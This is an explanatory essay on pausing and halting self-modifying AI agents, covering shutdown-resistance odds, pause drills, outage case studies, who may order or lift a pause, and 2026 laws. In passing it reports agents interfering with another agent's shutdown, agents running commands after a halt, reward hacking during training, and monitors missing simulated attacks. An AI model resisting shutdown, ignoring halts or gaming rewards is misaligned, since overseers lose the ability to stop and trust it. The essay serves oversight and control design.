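The risk that an agent ignores a stop order and outside enforcement also fails is probably higher than the product of the two failure rates, because an agent that resists shutdown is also more likely to look for gaps in the enforcement. If the agent ignored 3.6% of stop orders and enforcement failed 1% of the time, both would fail together about once in 2,800 orders, assuming the failures were independent.

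Razzhigaev and colleagues report that no recorded episode of Ouroboros resisted operator shutdown. That is mildly reassuring after so many self-written changes, but they do not say how many times anyone tried to shut it down. If there were 30 attempts, seeing no resistance would still be consistent with a true resistance rate of nearly 10%. The panic command also ends the processes before the agent can respond, so resistance would have to appear earlier, perhaps as an edit that weakened the supervisor.

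Hope is also a single lineage, as its developers acknowledge. Each version inherits most of its code and memory from the one before, so its thousand or so commits are not independent tests. If half of all such lineages eventually came to resist shutdown, an observer who followed only one would have an even chance of never seeing resistance. Twenty separate lineages without any resistance would be better evidence, but would still not rule out a resistance rate of about 14%.

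## How operators test that a pause works

Operators can collect better evidence than Hope's record by deliberately ordering pauses, trying to get changes past them, and counting the results. They first have to decide what counts as success, because a status display can turn green for several reasons.

In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a relief valve stuck open and coolant escaped from the reactor. The President's Commission on the accident found that a light in the control room showed only that the signal to close the valve had been sent. The operators took it to mean that the valve had closed, and disregarded other signs of the leak. The plant had installed the light after the same valve stuck open a year earlier.

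### Four claims behind a green light

When the shop's screen shows "paused", the word could stand for any of four claims.

| Claim | Evidence for it | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The order was sent | An entry in the supervisor's log at 16:10 | The message got lost |
| The order was received | A reply from every component and store, with the new epoch number | A component replied and carried on |
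| No new change can start | A harmless change, attempted on every apply path and refused on each | A change that started earlier is still running, or the list of paths is incomplete |
| No change has landed since | Fingerprints that match the version the staff meant to freeze | Something outside the fingerprints changed |

*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, a 2026 paper on halting agents mid-task, scores whether an agent acknowledges a halt separately from whether it obeys. Agents ran a routine health check on a server, and the experimenters sent a halt after the first or second command. They recorded whether the agent's final message mentioned the halt and how many more commands the agent ran. An agent that ran three more commands and then reported the halt would pass only the first measure.

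Work that has already started can also continue after a stop. In an example from *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a user interrupted a 30-second command and immediately got the result "aborted before completion", but the command kept running and finished its work in all three trials.

*Stop Means Stop* (2026) found similar gaps in the frameworks that developers use to build agents. A tool could still take effect after the framework had reported the run as cancelled or timed out. In every tested framework with a step for human approval, only the branch that asked for approval paused, and a parallel branch could still act. Sending every action through one outside gate fixed this, which supports giving only the supervisor write access.

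Seeing no changes is also weak evidence that the freeze works, because the agent may not have tried to make any. If Hope's daily commits came at random times, it would go an hour without one about three times in four, even without a pause. An operator would have to wait nearly eleven hours before the chance of seeing no commits from an unpaused Hope fell below 5%.

The shop's screen could therefore show each claim separately, with the time of the last check:

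```
Pause ordered:         16:10:00
Confirmed by:          6 of 7 stores (waiting for: job schedule)
Test change refused:   6 of 7 paths, last tried 16:11:20
Unexpected changes:    none, last compared 16:12:05
```

Here the staff know that they have a pause with a hole in it, and where the hole is.

### Finding the paths and comparing versions

Every test depends on an inventory of apply paths, which staff can build from two lists: everything the agent reads before it acts, and everything its passwords and keys let it change. Anything on both lists is an apply path, even something nobody built for that purpose, such as a page on an outside website. Staff also have to trace copies, because text can reach the prompt indirectly, as Hope's log does through its digests.

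The inventory goes out of date as the system grows. Razzhigaev and colleagues show that a skill installed in Ouroboros can add new tools and routes, so staff would have to check the inventory again after each installation.

Software can help find gaps. *The Unfireable Safety Kernel* (Dobrin and Chmiel, 2026) describes a separate program that allows or refuses an AI system's actions. A checklist blocks any deployment that lacks one of the required checkpoints, and a background process looks for permitted actions that bypassed them. The shop could similarly match every altered file to an entry in the supervisor's log.

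Staff who compare fingerprints from before and after a pause have to choose the right starting point. If version 42 landed during the pause at 16:11 and somebody took the first fingerprint at 16:12, the two fingerprints would match even though the system had changed. The first fingerprint should come from the records of version 41, which existed before the pause.

Separate fingerprints for the code, instructions, memory, schedule and model settings would show which part had changed. The fingerprints should leave out the order ledger, because it changes with every sale and staff would soon ignore the warnings. The supervisor should also check which version each process loaded when it started, since a process can keep running old code after somebody replaces the files.

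### Trying to get a change through

For the next test, operators use the agent's own account to try to save a meaningless string, such as "pause-test-0731", to memory. They also try to add a comment to the code and schedule a job that does nothing. An engineer's account is unsuitable because it has different permissions.

The same attempts have to succeed on a copy of the system with the pause off. Otherwise, a refusal could be due to a mistyped password rather than the pause. In the halt experiment with the server health check, agents similarly ran the task without a halt to confirm that they would normally finish it.

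A reply of "refused" is evidence only of what the check decided, so staff should also search the store for the string. Dobrin and Chmiel report that their separate authorisation process refused all 300 self-modifications attempted under a kill switch, but they tested only its decisions and did not confirm that an allowed change would have persisted.

**Restart during the pause.** The staff restart the agent, then the supervisor, then the computer each runs on. After each restart, they repeat the harmless change before touching any control. The system should come back paused, with version 41 in use and an epoch number no lower than before. The test needs a dummy payment provider, because *Stop Means Stop* found that resuming a run could repeat an action the agent had already taken. With the real provider, the test could pay a customer twice.

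**Loss of contact with the supervisor.** An engineer blocks the connection to the supervisor while the test account attempts a harmless change every second. The attempts should start failing once the lease expires and keep failing until contact returns, while customers' orders continue. The engineer can then restore the connection but make the supervisor send unreadable replies, which should have the same effect. None of the refused changes should take effect when the supervisor works properly again.

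### Timing a drill

A drill combines these tests under realistic conditions. Tsipursky's *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command* proposes one for network operators. An employee asks a test agent to make several harmless simulated changes, including a pending supplier notice and a queued account update. Halfway through, the employee withdraws permission. Somebody then independently checks whether the queued actions stopped, the credentials became invalid, the delegated tasks ended and the logs recorded what happened.

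Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* calls this a stand-down drill and argues that agents that work as a team must also be tested as a team. At the shop, the drill should begin while the sub-agents are busy and a deployment is under way, because pausing an idle system does not test what happens to changes in progress.

The staff should record when the simulated fault began, when somebody noticed it, when the manager ordered the pause and when the last change landed. They can compare the time between the order and the last change with the 33 seconds calculated for the shop's lease. If a change lands after 50 seconds, one of the assumptions in that calculation is wrong. If a request arrives in the same millisecond as the stop, a test may count it as coming after the stop, a problem that *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* lists. Numbering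 the supervisor's log entries in order avoids relying on the clock.

Google Cloud's outage of 12 June 2025 shows why the timing should start with the fault. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from a Google Cloud customer, reproduces Google's incident report. Google had added a feature to the program that checks whether requests are within customers' limits. It installed the feature region by region, but the faulty part never ran during the rollout because only a particular kind of policy change could trigger it. When such a change arrived with blank fields, it spread worldwide within seconds and the checking programs crashed repeatedly.

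The feature came with a "red button", a switch to turn off that part of the program. Engineers began investigating within 2 minutes and found the cause within 10. The red button was ready to roll out about 25 minutes after the outage began, and the rollout was complete within 40. In one large region, full recovery took up to about 2 hours and 40 minutes because so many programs restarted at once that they overloaded a database.

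The switch existed from the start, but engineers spent about 15 minutes preparing it and up to another 15 rolling it out. They could have learned to expect that delay from a drill. Google also couldn't post its first public report for about an hour, because the outage had taken down its status page. Some customers' monitoring also ran on Google Cloud and failed with it. The shop should run its pause display on a different service from the one its agent uses.

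### What repeated success proves

Suppose the shop runs twenty drills and the pause works every time. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean drills in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that is still possible at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Clean drills | Highest failure rate still possible | Time needed at one drill a week |
|---|---|---|
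| 5 | 45% | 5 weeks |
| 20 | 14% | Under 5 months |
| 100 | 3% | Nearly 2 years |
| 300 | 1% | Nearly 6 years |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | More than 57 years |

The 14% is an upper confidence limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. A pause that failed 14% of the time would still work in all twenty drills about one time in twenty.

A single failure raises the limit a lot. One stop test in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* failed once in ten grouped runs, and nobody found the cause. By the same method, the true failure rate could be as high as 39%. Staff have to keep such a failure in the count, even if they blame it on bad luck and run the test again.

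The formula also assumes independent trials of the same kind. Three hundred attempted changes during one pause test the refusals 300 times but the switch only once. If every drill takes place on a quiet Tuesday morning with the best engineer on duty, the results are weak evidence of how a pause would work on a Saturday night.

A pause is harder to test in a system that changes itself, because any commit could break a stop routine that has worked twenty times. At Hope's average rate, about 47 commits would land between weekly drills. Staff should repeat the relevant tests after any change to an apply path, a process that the supervisor has to stop, or the choice of model.

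A pause that works in a drill with one agent may not work with several. In a September 2026 study, agents interfered with another agent's shutdown in 38.3% of multi-agent runs and 8.4% of control runs, according to Financial Express' *AI 'kill switch' explained*.

Simulation can add trials faster. Biyani and colleagues used recorded sessions, which let them choose when each stop request came and try six scenarios, from a plain request to an emergency order from a manager. The shop could do the same with its own records and test stop requests at hundreds of moments without interrupting an order. But a recording has no deployment program to stop, so these trials test only the model's response, not the enforcement.

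Real incidents provide few tests of technical kill switches. Perez's *The Law of Stop* (2026) examined 1,213 recorded AI incidents and found that people stopped the system in 241 of them. Technical kill switches were the least common of the five ways people stopped a system.

### A switch used on an unfamiliar rule

Cloudflare's kill switch disables malfunctioning rules in the software that filters web traffic. Engineers had used it successfully several times before the outage of 5 December 2025. That day, they followed the standard procedure and used it to turn off the rules behind an internal testing tool.

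Cloudflare (2025) reports that before this incident, nobody had ever applied the switch to a rule with the action "execute", which runs another set of rules. The software correctly skipped the rule, but a later step tried to read the skipped rule's results, which did not exist, and failed. The error had been in the code for years.

The change went out at 08:47 UTC and took full effect by 08:48. Automatic alerts led the company to declare an incident at 08:50. Engineers reversed the change at 09:11, and service was back to normal a minute later.

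The earlier successes were evidence only about other kinds of rule, so even a hundred of them would not have exposed this error. Similarly, the shop's staff would learn little about freezing the schedule from twenty drills that froze only memory and code. If the order software needs a stock report from a nightly job, and the pause blocks that job, the agent might stop taking orders. Each drill should therefore include some test orders, because a pause that stops the shop has failed even if it blocks every change.

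### Whether to drill on the live service

Critics of live drills can point to Cloudflare's outage, in which using the switch caused the damage. A bank or hospital would have good reason to hesitate before using such a switch only as a test.

A power failure at one of Google Cloud's British data centres in October 2026 provides evidence for both sides. A routine load test of the emergency generators on 14 October found problems, and staff disconnected one of the two mains feeds for repairs. On 20 October, a cable fault cut off the other feed. Google Cloud (2026) reports that the generators did not start because their controller measured the voltage upstream of the open circuit breaker, so the disconnected feed looked like a healthy supply. The standby controller used the same logic, and the batteries ran out within minutes. The disruption lasted 6 hours and 8 minutes.

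Without the load test, the second feed would probably have been connected when the cable failed. But the test had found problems, and the controller's error would still have been there the next time somebody disconnected a feed. Google responded with more testing, including full-load transfers to the generators, and site staff now practise the emergency procedure twice per shift.

The case for using switches despite the risk is that complex systems will eventually behave in ways nobody expected, and engineers can respond better when they have more ways to alter a running system. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) makes this argument for kill switches. This only helps if the switch works, and staff will discover a fault in an unused switch when something else is already wrong.

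The objection is much stronger for a kill switch than for a pause. If a pause drill goes as planned, customers keep getting answers and the system just delays changing itself. A kill-switch drill interrupts everybody, so the shop could run most of those drills on a copy and do one live each quarter, at a quiet hour with staff ready to take orders by hand.

A copy can't fully replace live drills, because it has different keys, network rules and outside connections, and an apply path may exist only in the live system. The staff can start with the copy, move to one live server and then pause the whole service. Before the live stages, they should practise lifting the pause and agree on what would end the drill early. Cloudflare took 21 minutes to reverse the change after declaring an incident. The shop should be able to lift its pause much faster, with an engineer already watching test orders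 and ready to act.

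## Who may order a pause, and how it ends

An engineer can lift the pause right after a drill, because everybody knows that nothing was wrong, but after a real alarm somebody has to judge whether the agent can safely change itself again. If that person is wrong, the double refunds may come back, so the shop should let fewer people lift a pause than order one.

| Who | May order a stricter state | May order a looser state |
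|---|---|---|
| Any employee | Yes, up to observe-only mode | No |
| An automatic alarm | Yes, up to observe-only mode | No |
| The duty manager | Yes, including a halt | Only after a proven false alarm |
| Two named people together, one of whom did not build the agent | Yes, including a halt | Yes |
| The agent | Yes, up to observe-only mode | Never |

The agent may ask the supervisor for a pause because a pause only takes powers away from it. It may not halt itself, since that would erase the evidence in its working memory. Neither the agent, its sub-agents nor any script it has written may loosen a pause.

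### Why a hunch justifies a pause but not a restart

Let p be the probability that something is really wrong, C the cost of an unnecessary pause, and L the loss if the agent changes itself while something is wrong. If a pause would prevent that loss, it is worth ordering when

p × L > (1 − p) × C, which is the same as p > C / (C + L).

Suppose a day's freeze costs the shop $20 in staff time and a bad change costs $2,000. A freeze is then worthwhile if the chance of a real fault is above 1%. A halt that loses $800 of orders is worthwhile only if that chance is above 29%. An employee with a vague suspicion therefore has good reason to freeze the agent, but not to shut it down.

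The same threshold applies to lifting the pause. The staff should have enough evidence to be about 99% sure that nothing is wrong.

This reasoning assumes that somebody is using the extra day to investigate. Otherwise, waiting adds to the cost without producing evidence. A 30-day freeze costs $600, which raises the threshold to 23%. Every pause therefore needs an investigator and a date for a decision.

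People who are allowed to stop something may still not do it. *The Law of Stop* describes a February 2026 accident at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, in which a man fell on an escalator and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, until a transit employee stopped the escalator. He died ten days later. The shop should name one person on each shift who must order a pause when in doubt, and let alarms trigger a pause without waiting for that person.

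Alarms also miss things. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, with ten trials. The monitoring missed half of the attacks every time and consistently caught only eight. Running the same alarm again is therefore a poor way to check its result. A count of double payments from the provider's own list would be a better check, because it doesn't depend on a model's judgement.

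### False alarms and malicious pauses

Suppose the shop's alarm triggers a false pause on one day in fifty, about seven times a year. If someone on a rota can lift each one within two hours, the agent loses about 15 hours a year when it could change itself. If only the owner can lift it, and takes three days to respond, the agent loses about 22 days. "Few may loosen" should therefore mean a small rota rather than one person.

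If real faults occur on one day in a thousand, the staff will see about twenty false alarms for every real one, and may start lifting pauses out of habit. To prevent this, the duty manager should have to explain why the alarm went off before lifting a pause, for example "the provider listed one payment twice and has corrected its list." If the staff have found nothing, they should keep looking.

An alarm should not be able to lift its own pause. AWS reports that during its October 2025 outage, software removed machines when they failed a health check and put them back when they passed the next one. This switching overloaded the health-check system, which then triggered larger removals. If the shop's alarm could lift its own pauses in this way, the agent could apply changes between them.

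Amazon responded partly by limiting how much capacity one load balancer, which spreads traffic across machines, can remove during such a failure. Similarly, the shop's alarms can freeze the agent but cannot close the shop.

A rival with a stolen password, or an angry employee, could also order pauses out of malice. Railways face this problem with passenger alarms, and *The Law of Stop* notes that using an alarm without reasonable cause is an offence punishable by a fine. The shop can accept every pause order from a verified account, ask for reasons afterwards, and withdraw the right from anyone who abuses it. The current pause should stay in place even then, in case the last warning was genuine.

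A malicious pause does limited damage because customers still get answers. An attacker might use one to keep a security hole open, but engineers can still fix it under an exception to the freeze. A malicious halt would close the shop, so fewer people should have that power. According to Axios, a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft lets an operator halt one request, one session, one agent or a whole company account. With such a product, the shop could let any assistant stop a session but let only the owner halt the whole account.

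### When several companies hold a switch

IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* discusses whether the vendor or the company's chief information officer should operate the switch when AI is built into a company's software. Often each can stop only part of the system. Perez, the law professor who wrote *The Law of Stop*, lists six places to interrupt an agent: the model, its links to tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the processors in those servers, and the power supply. The company using the agent may control the links to tools and the server that runs the agent's program, while its model provider controls the model and the servers that run it.

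A provider can therefore halt the shop's agent without asking the shop. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. If the shop's agent had run on Fable 5, it would have stopped, or switched to a substitute model and behaved differently.

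The supervisor can treat each party's order as separate and apply the strictest one in force. If the provider restores the model on Thursday, the freeze the shop ordered on Monday still holds. The shop should also agree in its contract who will warn whom, because Perez found no law that requires companies sharing an AI deployment to cooperate when somebody has to stop it.

### Restart as a decision of its own

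A pause doesn't fix the fault, so a restart requires evidence that the fault has been fixed. The shop's staff have found why customers received two refunds, and version 41.1 contains a patch. They need to know that the patch works before they let the agent change itself again.

If the old fault caused a double refund in one order in 500, the shop needs about 1,500 orders without a double refund before the chance of missing a surviving fault falls below 5%. At 200 orders a day, that takes about eight days. Tests with a dummy payment provider can supply evidence sooner.

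The staff can then return permissions in stages:

| Stage | Condition for starting it | What the agent regains |
|---|---|---|
| Suggest-only mode with refunds on | Version 41.1 passes tests with missing confirmations | The refund tool |
| First stage of limited self-change | 1,500 orders without a double refund | Writing delivery preferences to memory |
| Second stage of limited self-change | A week without an unexpected change | Ordinary edits outside the refund tool and approval rules |
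| Normal running | Staff have rechecked or discarded every old proposal | Its remaining permissions |

If something goes wrong, the system returns to the previous stage, or to a full freeze if the staff cannot tell which permission caused the problem. Restoring all permissions at once would make the cause harder to find.

AWS set two conditions for turning its DNS automation back on. The first, fixing the timing fault, deals with the known cause. The second, adding protections against incorrect plans, would also help if another fault produced a bad plan, so it is worth copying. At the shop, the equivalent is a rule in the payment system that blocks a second refund for the same order, whichever version of the agent requests it.

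Amazon turned the automatic removal of machines back on much sooner, 19 minutes after EC2 had recovered. By then the network settings were arriving normally again, and their delay was what had caused the wrong removals. When an outside failure causes a system's errors, the system may be ready to resume once that failure ends, but a fault in the system itself has to be repaired first.

EC2's recovery also shows why staff should not release everything that has built up during a pause at once. By 5:28 a.m. the service could start new virtual computers again, but a backlog of network updates was waiting. The system that distributes those updates fell behind from 6:21 and did not return to normal speed until 10:36. Engineers began relaxing their limits on incoming requests at 11:23, as the service stabilised, and it recovered fully nearly two and a half hours later.

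The shop's queue of proposals is smaller, but many entries are out of date. The staff should recheck any they still want against version 41.1 and install them one at a time. Changing the state back to normal should never approve the queued proposals.

If nobody finds the cause, the two people responsible can keep the agent in suggest-only mode or allow it to change only parts that could not have produced the fault. They may eventually accept the risk of a full restart, but they should record that the cause is unknown and watch the agent more closely afterwards.

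A pause can also last longer than needed. For emergency orders by a government, Perez recommends a short time limit, renewable only if the agency shows again that the order is necessary. The limit protects a company from an agency that forgets the order or abuses its power. If a company's own internal pause expired automatically, self-change could restart before anyone had looked at the evidence. An internal pause should instead have a deadline for deciding whether to end it. If nobody decides by then, the pause should continue and the question should go to the owner.

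### What AI companies paused in 2026

When Anthropic withdrew its two models in June, the government had pointed to a method of getting past their safeguards. Anthropic objected that the method was narrow and already known, and that nobody had shown any harm. It then trained a classifier, a program that recognises and blocks certain requests, to stop the method. Perez reports that the government validated the remedy and that access returned in stages, ending with Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July.

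That stop was very broad, since it took the models away from users the order did not cover. The restart was narrower and better reasoned, because it depended on a specific repair that someone outside the company had checked.

OpenAI's pause on Astra, a model in development, was partial from the start. On 7 August OpenAI reported that it could not rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in the company's safety framework. It paused internal activities with Astra that did not meet strengthened security controls and moved the model to isolated test environments with restricted access to networks and tools, but development continued.

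OpenAI's pause did not cover work that met the controls, so in effect it included its own condition for resuming. An operator could pause a self-changing system the same way, for example by freezing each apply path until it passes a test. The weakness is that the company that wants to resume also judges whether it has met the condition.

On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed two earlier interventions. In February it had rolled back the training of Mythos Preview after finding reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. In April it had frozen production reinforcement learning environments, the settings in which a model practises tasks and receives scores. It announced neither at the time, so outsiders could not ask what conditions had to be met before work resumed.

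The companies' written policies mostly concern development and release. Perez found that the frontier safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI provide for delaying or withholding a model, but not for halting one already running. Microsoft's more general standard comes closer to a partial pause, because it requires developers to describe how they would roll back a system or turn off features, and how long each step would take to reach every user.

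### What the law covers

In a survey dated 4 October 2026, Perez examined forty laws, standards and policies on AI. Seven contain a binding requirement about stopping, and three of those apply to a system in operation. None states who may authorise a return to service, or on what evidence.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to build high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can "intervene in the operation" or stop the system with a button or similar procedure. The system must then "come to a halt in a safe state", but the Act does not define "safe state". Like the Act's other high-risk requirements, including the logging duty, Article 14 will apply from December 2027 at the earliest.

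The word "intervene" leaves room for a partial pause, but the Act doesn't require a way to freeze self-change while other work continues. An accompanying recital, which helps interpret the law, favours built-in limits that the system cannot override. A supervisor that the agent cannot edit would be consistent with this. A company using a high-risk system must also suspend its use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used according to the instructions. Public authorities can have a system withdrawn or recalled, but they cannot order anyone to use the stop button.

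In the United States, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is still a bill. According to the U.S. Congress record, its sponsors introduced it in the House on 23 July. It would cover companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue from an AI system whose development used more than $100 million of computing. The shop would be exempt, but its model provider might be covered.

These companies would have to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or kinds of use, and shut the system down. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a proportionate response. Such incidents include sabotage of a lawful shutdown order and a system pursuing an unintended goal, for instance by altering its safety restrictions without permission. Some forms of self-change could therefore trigger the Secretary's power.

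Rep. Ted Lieu, one of the bill's two sponsors, argues that the June order against Anthropic's models left the government with no option between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown. His office says the bill would "authorize and establish a graduated response framework", but the text only directs the Secretary to consider requiring one. The possible measures include slowing a system down, disabling one of its capabilities, and moving work to a backup or an earlier version. Disabling a capability could cover a freeze on self-change, although the bill does not mention one.

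The bill makes an order easier to impose than to lift. It sets no time limit on the order and no conditions for resuming. A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force during the review, and the request fails if the Secretary doesn't answer within five days. The company can also go to a federal appeals court, and must preserve the model's weights and operating records, which would help an investigation.

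IT Brew reports that a Senate bill announced in September proposes an "emergency button" to help shut down AI systems. As described, the bill concerns shutdown rather than partial pauses.

Laws and proposals elsewhere vary in how much they allow short of a halt.

| Law or proposal | Who can trigger or order a stop | Does it cover partial measures? |
|---|---|---|
| Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026 | Developers, providers or public agencies, after a serious incident | Yes, including repair and temporary suspension |
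| South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | The head of any central government agency, to prevent imminent harm to people | No, only emergency shutdown |
| China's 2026 rules on human-like AI services | The provider, on discovering a major security threat | Yes, it may limit functions or stop the service |
| California's PAUSE Act, which did not become law | The chatbot's operator, after a user's second credible sign of crisis within 72 hours | Yes, it would silence the chatbot in that exchange |

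The PAUSE Act is unusual because it included a rule for restarting. A paused chatbot would have stayed silent until a human moderator reviewed the exchange and decided what to do. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, requires companies to report serious incidents but gives nobody the power to interrupt a model.

### How often somebody stops a harmful system

To find out whether missing legal powers matter in practice, Perez used the May 2026 version of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms. He set aside 80 incidents for developing his method and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify the other 1,400 from the same reports. He excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental, which left 1,213.

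Nobody stopped the system in 972 of these incidents, or 80%. In 340 of them, a stop was available but went unused. In the other 632, or 52% of all the incidents, a stop was possible in principle, but somebody would first have had to create the technology or the legal authority for it.

The definition of a stop is strict and excludes any that comes after the harm is complete. When a security robot in a shopping mall hit a small child and carried on with its patrol, the mall took its robots out of service within days, but the case still counts as "no stop". Failures are also overrepresented in the database, since a stop that prevents harm is less likely to make the news. The 80% therefore describes reported incidents and is not a general failure rate for stop mechanisms.

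Perez attributes 506 of the 632 missing stops to a lack of legal authority and 126 to a lack of technology. This result depends heavily on a rule that counted harms from AI-generated content on platforms, such as deepfakes, as legal gaps by definition. Claude cited that rule in 331 of the 506 cases. Without those cases, 175 legal gaps and 126 technical ones remain, so the legal share falls from 80% to 58%. Counting the 331 as technical gaps would reduce it to 28%. Perez acknowledges that the finding is sensitive to this choice, although his own test reclassified only 78 cases and left the legal share at 68% or more.

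The classification of individual cases is also uncertain. The two models agreed on whether and how somebody stopped the system in 80% of cases, but they agreed on whether a stop had been feasible in only 60%. Perez registered his rules for settling disagreements before applying them to the full set, and unresolved cases generally counted against his argument. He also checked 24 of the harder cases on which the models agreed, and reclassified five.

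For systems that act with little supervision, by contrast, 30 of the missing stops were technical and 5 were legal gaps. Most of the 30 involved vehicles or robots, and only 6 involved software agents. The study also recorded who or what stopped a system but did not distinguish partial pauses from full halts, so it cannot show how often freezing self-change would have been enough.
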